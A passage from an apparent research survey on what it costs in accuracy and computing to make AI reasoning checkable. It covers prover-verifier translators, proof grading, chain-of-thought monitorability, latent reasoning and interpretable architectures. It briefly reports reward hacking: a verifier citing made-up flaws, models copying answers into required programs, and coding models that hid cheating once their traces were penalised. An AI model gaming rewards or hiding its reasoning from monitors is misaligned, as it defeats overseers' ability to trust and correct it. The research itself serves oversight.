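The translator's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to finish with it, and training penalised any other answer. The translator gave the solver's answer on 99.8% of the test problems, so its accuracy could hardly differ from the solver's. Kim and Lee ran no human test of the question that matters, whether the rewritten solutions were easier to check. They observed only that the solutions became shorter and more structured.

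Their own example shows why a test is needed. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's solution calculates 42 and 126, then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives 126. To tell which is right, a reader has to remember that the problem asked for the total and do the addition.

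The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator wrote up those answers too. For a wrong answer, a solution that the verifier scored below average got a reward of −2. One that scored above average got a smaller penalty, because the scores were standardised in groups of four, which limited them to about 1.7 above the average. Training therefore favoured a fairly convincing defence of a wrong answer over an unconvincing one.

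The 27% for the older method probably exaggerates its weakness, since OpenAI reported that the original version kept half of the gain. Kim and Lee used much smaller models and a different training algorithm. They also gave the sneaky prover the right answer, which OpenAI had not done, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. The older prover also had no scratchpad to reason in before writing its proof, while the translator received the solver's full working. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of the tax. A fairer comparison would give the older prover a scratchpad.

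Even a perfect translator would meet only some requirements. Like other explanations added after the fact, its solution may not show how the solver found the answer. The translated solution is enough for a teacher checking an answer key, but someone who wants to know whether the solver guessed or took a forbidden shortcut would have to read the original working. The developer also has to train a second model and generate a second text for every problem.

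### Later tests on school maths

Prompting a model to use a checkable format can avoid the loss of accuracy. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prompted three models to write self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and result. On 1,319 grade-school problems, the largest model scored 95.9% in this format and 95.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The smallest model improved from 36.7% to 48.7%. But the solutions were about three times as long, so generating them would take roughly three times as much computing.

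The new format didn't help readers find mistakes. Eighty people checked four solutions each. Those given the new format judged 62% correctly and those given ordinary solutions judged 68% correctly, a difference that was not statistically significant. People still rated the new format easier to use and more useful. Schröppel thinks the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure.

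The tax reappeared in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2025), which required solutions to be written as programs. Prolog is a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve school problems in Prolog. When they rewarded it mainly for correct answers, the model reasoned in ordinary language and used Prolog only for the last calculation. Models writing programs for a solver sometimes do something similar, copying in an answer they have already worked out.

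The researchers therefore tried rewarding programs that had their own rules and arithmetic constraints. The results also depended on the prompt. These are for 375 problems, with up to 20 tries at producing a program that returned a number:

| What the prompt asked for | Main reward | Correct | Programs with the required structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered reasoning steps | Correctness | 89.9% | 1.6% |
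| Numbered reasoning steps | Correctness and structure | 83.7% | 89.6% |
| Every number as a named fact | Correctness | 66.9% | 94.7% |
| Every number as a named fact | Correctness and structure | 62.4% | 90.4% |
| A review of the reasoning before coding | Correctness | 88.5% | 1.3% |
| A review of the reasoning before coding | Correctness and structure | 87.7% | 91.5% |

Mellgren and colleagues emphasise the programs with named facts and conclude that developers must choose between accuracy and auditability. The last row suggests that the loss of accuracy can be much smaller. The version in that row scored 2.1 points below the most accurate version, a difference that could easily be chance with 375 problems.

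With a single try, the most accurate version scored 85.3%, and the best version with mostly well-structured programs scored 72.0%. Allowing more tries recovered most of that 13-point gap, so much of the remaining burden is extra computing. The structure score is only a proxy for how easily people can check the programs, since nobody tested whether people could find errors in them.

### Harder maths and formal proofs

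A program can grade the numerical answer to a school problem, so a model can score well with bad reasoning, but a proof has to be graded on its reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade competition proofs as 1 (rigorous), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (seriously flawed), using grades from mathematicians. At first the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade and citing made-up flaws, so they trained another model to check that the flaws it listed were real. The average quality score of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate.

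The model that wrote the proofs earned 76% of its reward for the proof and 24% for assessing it accurately. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. The search behind these results used a lot of computing. It started each problem with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks, then ran up to 16 rounds of revision.

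Shao and colleagues had no version of their model trained for correctness alone, so their results can't show whether requiring rigour reduced capability. Any reduction may be small here, because a proof with gaps isn't a correct proof. Their verifier was as large as the prover, and Kirchner and colleagues had got poor legibility with that arrangement. Experts graded the final proofs, but nobody tested whether weaker readers could check them.

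A stricter approach is to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), systems that wrote such formal proofs were still far behind those that wrote in ordinary language. AI systems have since produced formal proofs of research results, including ten that OpenAI published in 2026.

Software can check those ten proofs, though they are hard for people to read. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) reports that they take up 20.6 megabytes of Lean. A person who trusts the software has to read only the statements of what they prove, which total 55.6 kilobytes, or about 0.26% as much. But the statements are not easy to read either. They define the key mathematical ideas afresh instead of using the standard library's definitions, so a reader has to make sure that each definition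 means what it should. One contested statement is 223 lines long.

Mathematicians may also want to learn from a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the proofs dense and unreadable, and argue that a result becomes part of mathematics only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it. Their argument concerns the purpose of proof, and they don't measure how much capability would have been lost by making the proofs more readable. A translator that worked on research-level proofs could in principle explain them afterwards without changing the results.

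### Code, law and science

For code, the apparent loss in correctness depends on the test. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten techniques for improving the quality of code from language models, giving each the same number of model calls. One technique, in which the model revises its code after a program flags style and maintenance problems, lowered correctness by up to 9.94 points on a well-known set of short exercises. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

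Kadam suspects that the models had seen the older exercises in training. Revising a correct solution that a model has memorised brings little benefit and may break it. The revised code had fewer flagged problems, but a language model acting as judge rated it lower for every model tested, so it was not clearly more readable. Only 70 of the 628 earlier studies that Kadam reviewed had measured any aspect of quality besides the one targeted for improvement.

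A developer can also require code to come with a proof that it meets its specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) rewarded a model for code that a proof-checking program accepted, which raised its success rate on new problems from 66.1% to 93.5%. Success on this benchmark requires passing the checker, so the gain doesn't show whether the model would have solved more problems if it hadn't had to write proofs.

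Hammond and Adam-Day, in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), used prover-verifier games to judge whether existing programs had bugs. A weaker model's accuracy rose by around 11% when it discussed a program with a stronger model, GPT-4o. The stronger model gave evidence about code it hadn't written, so the experiment doesn't measure any loss in its own ability to write programs.

*CLARity* (2025) describes a model rewarded for consistent reasoning in law and medicine. Experts who had passed their professional exams rated 50 of its responses and, on average, found them more readable and more professional than those of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. These ratings don't show whether the experts could find mistakes more easily.

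*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compares the accuracy and legibility of 12 models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Its measure of legibility is how often weaker models reach the right answer after being given the first part of a stronger model's reasoning. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model came eleventh on this measure, but the third most accurate came first. Since the models differed in many other ways, the correlation can't show how much accuracy any of them would lose by writing more legibly.

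## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Current language models usually write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they give a solution. People who supervise AI systems read these traces, or have another model read them, to find out what a system is doing and why. A model's monitorability is how well they can do this.

The trace also helps the model solve problems. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a network can do only so much computation in one step, a limit called its depth. On a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. Readable reasoning was therefore a by-product of better performance, and requiring it is a disadvantage only if a model could do as well or better with text people can't follow, or with no text at all.

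### Training on the answer alone

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For a problem *x*, the model writes a trace *z* and then an answer *y*, and training maximises

$$E_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

where π is the model and *R* the reward. The trace does not appear in *R*. If two traces lead to the right answer equally often, training is indifferent between them, even if one is clear and the other is a jumble. If the jumble leads to the right answer slightly more often, training favours it.

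DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero almost exactly this way, rewarding only correct answers and a basic format. According to the DeepSeek-R1 paper of January 2025, the model's score on a mathematics competition for strong school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed languages, often within one solution.

Training on answers doesn't always make traces less informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models for 800 steps with rewards for correctness and format only. They planted hints in test questions and had another model judge from the trace whether the hint had affected the answer. They calculated a score by multiplying the share of affected cases the judge caught by the share of unaffected cases it cleared, so a perfect judge would get 1 and a coin flip would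 get 0.25. Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, and then it fell by 0.04. Training on a mixture of subjects raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09.

The largest gains came from adding tasks that require the model to follow precise instructions. Adding them after the other training raised the best scores from 0.54 and 0.42 to 0.64 and 0.57. This also required more computing, since training took 1,200 steps instead of 800. Monitorability did not reliably improve with performance, and in some subjects one rose as the other fell.

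### A reward for staying in one language

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

Training added this to the reward for a correct answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1. If the model mixes languages, it answers correctly 80% of the time with 70% of its words in the target language, for an average reward of 1.5. If it uses only the target language, it answers correctly 75% of the time, for an average of 1.75. Training then favors using only the target language, and accuracy falls by five percentage points. These numbers are invented, but any real loss from the reward would arise in the same way.

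DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly lowered performance. The January paper gives no scores for the comparison, but a later version describes a test on a model with 7 billion parameters. With the reward, the model's mathematics results were about the same and its coding results were slightly worse. Without the reward, its reasoning traces mixed languages more as training went on.

This is one of the few direct comparisons. The loss was small, but the requirement was also weak, since a trace can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the competition where R1-Zero had scored 71.0%, but this difference doesn't measure the effect of the language reward, because R1 also learned from thousands of readable examples and went through more stages of training.

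### Illegible traces

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 reasoning models. Most produced reasoning traces with passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, and then gave readable final answers. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. Traces also became less legible on harder questions.

Jose tested whether a model used the illegible text in its trace by making it answer from only the legible parts. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the model did use the illegible text. The fall is weaker evidence of how much accuracy a readable model would lose, because the test removed part of the working of a model that had never learned to do without it. A model trained to write legibly from the start could put the same intermediate results into plain words.

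Another of Jose's results suggests a much smaller loss of capability. When a model answered the same question many times, its more legible traces were just as likely to reach the right answer as its less legible ones. If that holds generally, a developer could generate several traces and keep a legible one without losing accuracy. This would take more computing. If one trace in three were legible, the developer would need three tries on average, and more on hard questions.

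### Two monitorability taxes

Researchers use "monitorability tax" for two different costs, one in forgone improvement and the other in computing.

The phrase comes from a March 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI on monitoring reasoning models for misbehaviour. They had one model read the reasoning traces of another that was learning to program, and penalised traces that revealed cheating. A little of this training made the second model more capable and better behaved. With too much, its traces stopped being informative, but much of the cheating continued. Developers can't easily tell when this has happened, so Baker and colleagues suggested that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on the traces altogether. The tax is the improvement developers give up by doing so.

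OpenAI has adopted this policy for its leading models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the company avoids training traces directly, even to make them shorter, more readable or more consistent in style, because the text might then no longer reflect how the model reasons. DeepSeek's language reward is this kind of training. It makes traces easier to read but could make them less faithful. DeepSeek's approach may therefore suit someone who wants to learn from a trace, but anyone auditing the model has more reason to prefer OpenAI's.

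The tax would shrink if developers found a safe way to train on traces. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a final stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which seeing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. For example, if yes and no are equally likely given the question alone, there is one bit of uncertainty. A trace that makes one answer 90% likely leaves 0.47 bits, so it supplies 0.53 bits of information. The training uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in three models whose traces earlier training had damaged, and also in models with undamaged traces. However, an informative trace may still be hard for a person to read.

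Guan and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor. Many models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how long they reason, so a developer who would have run a large model at low effort can instead run a smaller one at high effort. The smaller model reaches the same capability and writes a more informative trace, but it uses more computing in total. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

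If *c* is the computing needed per token (a word or piece of a word) and *n* is the number of tokens, the requirement multiplies the computing by

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{small}}}{c_{\text{large}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}$$

Two of OpenAI's models give a realistic value for the second ratio. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, notes that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, which makes the ratio 1.8. His essay appears in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If each of Luna's tokens took 80% as much computing as one of Sol's (an invented figure), *k* would be 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, a tax of 44%. At the 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices used earlier, that equals a delay of about 1.7 months.

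The tax disappears if each token from the smaller model takes less than 56% (1/1.8) of the computing that a token from the larger model takes. The smaller model then uses less computing in total, even though it writes 1.8 times as many tokens, and a developer would choose it without any interest in readability. A user still waits longer unless the smaller model writes at least 1.8 times as fast. Raschka's comparison covers only performance, so it doesn't show how much easier Luna's longer traces are to monitor.

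### Reasoning in vectors

When a model reasons in text, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The vector the model uses to choose that token might have 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Much of that capacity may be redundant, but the model discards nearly all of the vector each time it writes a token. Latent reasoning avoids this loss by passing vectors from step to step instead of words.

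Coconut, which researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, presented in December 2024, is the best-known early example. It takes the network's last internal vector and feeds it straight back in as the next input. Training begins with ordinary written steps and replaces them with vectors a few at a time. The researchers claimed that one vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore alternatives in parallel where text would commit it to one. They tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

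| Task | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 16.5% | 42.9% (25 tokens) | 34.1% (8 tokens) |
| Simple logic | 93.8% | 98.8% (93 tokens) | 99.8% (9 tokens) |
| Logic that needs planning | 76.7% | 77.5% (49 tokens) | 97.0% (14 tokens) |

Coconut's step counts include its vectors. On the planning task, which the researchers designed to require search, reasoning in text was 19.5 points less accurate than Coconut and took more than three times as many steps. On school mathematics, text also took three times as many steps but was 8.8 points more accurate. Whether readable reasoning lowered accuracy therefore depended on the task, even for one small model.

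Later methods did better on mathematics. CODI, from 2025, trains a model to do in vectors the reasoning it has learned to do in text. It was the first such method to match the accuracy of written reasoning on school mathematics with a model of GPT-2's size, and it compressed the reasoning about threefold. For that model and task, reasoning in text made the model slower but no less accurate.

Another approach is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers of a network several times before writing each token. ByteDance's Ouro models, also from 2025, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many tests. Looping mainly saves memory, because four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10.4 billion. Looped models can still write reasoning traces, but they can do more computation between tokens.

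Models that reason without text are not always harder to monitor. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written and latent reasoning on mathematics and question answering, again by testing whether a monitor could detect reliance on a hint. The monitor's success depended more on the task and on its access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words. Customers who use a model through a web service usually lack that access, so written reasoning is more useful to them than to the developer.

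### DiffusionGemma

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind, June 2026) examines a much larger model that reasons partly in vectors. It compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, an ordinary model with the same basic network. Gemma 4 writes one token at a time, while DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all at once, repeatedly, until they settle. Between revisions, it passes on the current draft and a vector for each position.

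The model is attractive because it can generate text faster. It usually needs 12 to 16 revisions to produce text that takes an ordinary model 256 passes, so 16 to 21 times fewer steps have to happen in sequence. But each revision processes all 256 positions, so the model does perhaps 12 to 16 times more arithmetic in total. Whether it is faster in practice depends on how much of the hardware would otherwise be idle. It usually helps most when a chip serves only a few users.

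Engels and colleagues measured how much reasoning could be hidden from people using opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between one point that a person can read and the next. If the vectors count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times Gemma's. That figure assumes 48 revisions. Normal use takes fewer, so the figure would be about a third as large. If people can read the vectors, DiffusionGemma's depth is only 1.1 times Gemma's.

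To see whether they can, the researchers replaced each vector with a blend of the few tokens it most resembled. This readable bottleneck left performance essentially unchanged on tests of coding, mathematics and science when it kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. Even in the earliest revisions, over 85% of these tokens were the final word, a neighbouring word or something similar to one of them. The model was about as easy to monitor as Gemma, although its traces were shorter.

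The result depends a lot on DiffusionGemma's design. The model builds its vectors by averaging the vectors of likely words, so they were already close to words. Coconut's vectors aren't restricted in this way. The monitoring tests also used long answers that filled many blocks, and DiffusionGemma works in order from one block to the next, like any other model. Engels and colleagues warn that different training could make later models much more opaque.

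They also found reasoning that the finished text doesn't show. They asked the model for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model often wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers and only then replaced it. To see that step, a reader would need all the intermediate drafts, which means storing and looking through 12 to 16 versions of every block.

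### Less need for written reasoning

Leading models that still write reasoning traces depend on them less than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

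AISI tested what models could solve with no written working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the model answers at once.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 sets of tasks, of which these are five:

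| Correct without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The analysis estimates that Astra has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra did too well for the tests to find its limit. The raw calculation gave 150 minutes, which fell to 19 only after the researchers added ten hypothetical sets of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The scores in the table don't depend on that assumption.

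Meaningless text also helped. Adding a count from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12.4 points, presumably because the extra tokens allowed more computation. This is a placebo test of the trace, like the one with swapped maze solutions, and it implies that some of the accuracy a trace adds may not depend on the trace's content.

### Why the need is falling

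Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study from November, found that models reason better without a trace when their perplexity is lower. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of a language model's pretraining. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

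Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture also helped. Hashim cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Raschka doubts that looping matters much here. He thinks stronger models write less because they have fewer mistakes to correct.

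That probably explains some of the shortening, but shorter traces can't fully explain the lower monitorability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted by The Stack, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol. So Astra's output was harder to monitor even when it was as long as Sol's. The comparison doesn't show whether looping, lower perplexity or something else was responsible.

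### The price of requiring text

Requiring a readable trace adds no tokens when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, but when the model can solve the problem directly, the whole trace is there for the reader. Suppose a trace takes 2,000 tokens and an answer takes 10, and an unconstrained system writes a trace only for the competition problems it can't solve directly. GPT-5.5, which solves 39% directly, would average 0.39 × 10 + 0.61 × 2,010, or 1,230 tokens per problem. Astra, which solves 77% directly, would average 470. A buyer who requires a trace every time pays for 2,010 tokens per problem with either model, which is 1.6 times as many as necessary with the older model and 4.3 times as many with the newer one. The true multiples are lower because no real system knows perfectly which problems it can solve directly. The token lengths are invented, but the multiple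 grows between the two models because of their measured scores.

Even with that sacrifice, the developer may not see how the model reached its answer. A model that has already found the answer can write a plausible derivation afterwards. To make sure the reasoning passes through the text, the developer has to use a model that can't find the answer without writing it out. This may be why the trade that Guan and colleagues found works, since smaller models generally have higher perplexity and so need to write more.

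Restraining a leading model in the same way would sacrifice far more capability. If models can reason silently because they predict text better, a developer can't limit silent reasoning without making prediction somewhat worse, and better prediction improves almost everything a model does. Avoiding loops and similar designs sacrifices less. Hashim notes that looping gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, so a developer who rules it out would mainly need more memory and spend more on running the model.

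A buyer can also stay with an older model. Someone who chose GPT-5.6 Sol over Astra because Sol's traces are more informative would get a much weaker model on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, where Raschka gives scores of 7.8% for Sol and 99.9% for Astra. Astra is newer and better in many ways unrelated to its traces, so most of that gap may have nothing to do with readability. The buyer would still lose that performance, at least until someone builds a model as strong as Astra that has to write its reasoning down.

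## How the cost changes as systems get stronger

A measured capability cost applies to the systems tested, but anyone writing a requirement into a contract or law also needs to know the cost for later systems. Several results suggest that the cost can grow. Additive models have fallen further behind black boxes on TabArena as the black boxes improved, the gap between chess engines and human play keeps widening, and leading language models can solve more and more problems without writing out their reasoning.

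### Measuring growth

To estimate how much the capability loss grows, the analyst repeats the comparison at several capability levels. At each level, the two systems get the same training compute and differ only in whether their outputs must be understandable to people. Using one family of models with one training recipe helps, because systems from different developers also differ in ways unrelated to understandability.

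The reader's skills, time limit and test have to stay the same for every system compared. If the reader is a language model that the analyst upgrades along with the systems, the requirement gets easier to meet at each step and the capability cost may seem to fall. But a fixed reader can become too weak for the test to work, as the smallest verifiers did for OpenAI's prover. The tasks should include some that only the stronger systems can solve, because the reader is most likely to struggle with those.

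### Three shapes

The cost can follow three broad patterns. With a ceiling, the constrained system stops improving while the other continues. With a constant multiple, the constrained system can reach any score the other reaches, but always needs, say, four times the compute. With a closing gap, the multiple shrinks towards one. In these invented scores, the unconstrained system gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute:

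| Compute | Unconstrained | Ceiling | Constant multiple | Closing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 10 | 50 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 100 | 60 | 49 | 54 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 50 | 64 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 50 | 74 | 80 |

An analyst who measured only the first two levels would see a loss of 6 points both times and could not tell which column the system belonged to. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so two levels are not enough to test whether the trend is straight. A third level can reveal a bend, but if each score is uncertain by 2 or 3 points, detecting one may take four or five levels spread over a wide range of compute.

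The most useful measure is the compute multiple, which is the constrained system's compute divided by the compute the unconstrained system would need for the same score. For example, the ceiling system scores 50 with 1,000 units of compute and the unconstrained system does so with 10, so the multiple is 100. The multiple is about 4 in every column at the first two levels. It then stays there in the constant-multiple column and falls to 2.5, 1.6 and 1 in the last column. In the ceiling column it rises to about 13, 100 and 1,000, and the constrained system cannot reach 51 with any amount of compute.

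The gap in points can mislead when both systems approach a perfect score. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate, and the constrained system always needs ten times the compute to match the unconstrained one. If the unconstrained system's error falls from 20% to 10% to 5%, the constrained system's falls from 40% to 20% to 10%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, which looks like the third pattern, even though the constrained system still needs ten times the compute.

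### Language models with readable parts

Researchers have rarely varied both the strictness of the requirement and the size of the model, but Gao and colleagues did so when they trained weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI. Stricter limits on the number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, while widening the network made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider network has more places to put the same number of nonzero weights, so each unit has fewer connections to trace.

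The experiment can't establish that the gap closes as models grow, because Gao and colleagues give the extra compute as a single range, 100 to 1,000 times, and don't say how it changed with size. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which would limit how large interpretable models can get if nobody finds a way around it.

The researchers measured circuit sizes on the same 20 simple coding tasks as the models grew, so the sizes are comparable but don't reflect what the larger models had newly learned to do. The circuits they worked out by hand, which took roughly a day each, give some idea of what harder tasks involve. The parts that choose the right quotation mark to close a string have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main parts that count nested brackets have 283 connections, and minor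 parts that the researchers left out of their account add another 1,217.

Gao and colleagues understood the bracket circuit well enough to predict a mistake. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. But the researchers expect circuits for complex behaviour in stronger models to be extremely large, and they concede that such behaviour may have no simple description.

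A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, reports a much lower cost with a different design. Each unit in the network's feed-forward layers takes two signals, *A* and *B*, that lie between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and combines them as

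$$A \text{ and } B = A\,B, \qquad A \text{ and not } B = A\,(1-B)$$

If *A* is 0.9 and *B* is 0.2, the results are 0.18 and 0.72, so the unit reports that *A* is present without *B*. Signals near 0.5 are hard to read, so training penalises *v*(1 − *v*) for each signal *v*, which is largest in the middle. On its own, this penalty ruined the model. For a signal with mean μ,

$$E[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}(v)$$

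A signal stuck at 0 or 1 makes this zero but carries no information, and most of the feed-forward signals ended up stuck. Only 2% were still decisive and responsive to the input. Adding a penalty for signals that hardly vary raised that to 25%, and letting each unit learn how far to behave like an ordinary one raised it to 78%. Oskin reports that quality matched a conventional transformer's.

Oskin tested only one model size, 125 million parameters, and trained each version once. Requiring signals to be decisive also doesn't ensure that anyone can name what they mean. Only 39% of the feed-forward units made a contribution to the output that matched a recognisable category of words. Oskin adds that earlier versions became unstable late in training when more than about half of a layer consisted of these logical units, so readability could be increased without a loss of capability only up to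 a point.

The two designs differ so much in cost partly because Gao and colleagues want a whole task to run through a few traceable connections, while Oskin wants individual signals to be clear and lets them combine freely.

### What theory allows

Complexity theory gives some reason to hope that checking answers need not get harder as fast as finding them does. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover convinces a weak verifier by answering questions that the verifier chooses at random. A prover with unlimited computing power can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory could solve, even if solving it would take that computer longer than the age of the universe.

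The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced around 1990. Suppose the prover claims that the values of

$$g(x,y) = x + 2xy + 3y$$

add up to 10 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the claim is true, but the verifier wants to avoid adding them all up. The protocol removes one variable at a time:

1. The prover adds up over *y* only and sends the resulting formula, 4*x* + 3. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10.
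2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The formula gives 23, so the prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 23.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, *y*) = 13*y* + 5. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 18, which add up to 23.
4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 4. The formula gives 57. The verifier then works out *g*(5, 4) directly, gets 57 and accepts.

A prover who claimed that the total was 11 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 5*x* + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false and true formulas almost always give different values at a random *x*. At *x* = 5, the false formula gives 28 and the true one gives 23, so the prover has to defend another false claim, which the verifier catches in the last step by doing its own calculation. If the verifier chooses from 101 numbers, with arithmetic modulo 101, it accepts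 a false claim at most about 2% of the time, and a larger range makes that chance negligible.

The protocol saves nothing with two variables, but each further variable doubles the number of values in the sum and adds only one round for the verifier. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion values, and the verifier needs 30 rounds and one evaluation of the formula.

In the general theorem, the prover may need an astronomical amount of computing. Doubly efficient proofs, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced in 2008, limit the work of both the prover and the verifier. For computations that split into many parallel parts, the verifier's work grows little faster than the size of the input, and the prover's work is at most a fixed power of the work needed to compute the answer. For some kinds of computation, later versions have reduced the prover's work to a constant multiple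 of the work needed to compute the answer, which is the second pattern in the table. This multiple can be large in practice.

These guarantees apply only to questions that someone has stated formally. The protocol can check the claim "this sum equals 10", but it can't check "this treatment is best for the patient" until someone defines "best" formally. A developer could prove that a diagnosis came from a particular neural network, but the diagnosis might still be wrong. The verifier also learns that an answer is right without learning why, so an interactive proof makes the answer checkable but gives a person little reasoning to follow.

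### What a machine check establishes

Mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions, because its claims can be stated exactly. The Lean language lets the prover write down the whole argument, so the checker doesn't have to ask questions. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

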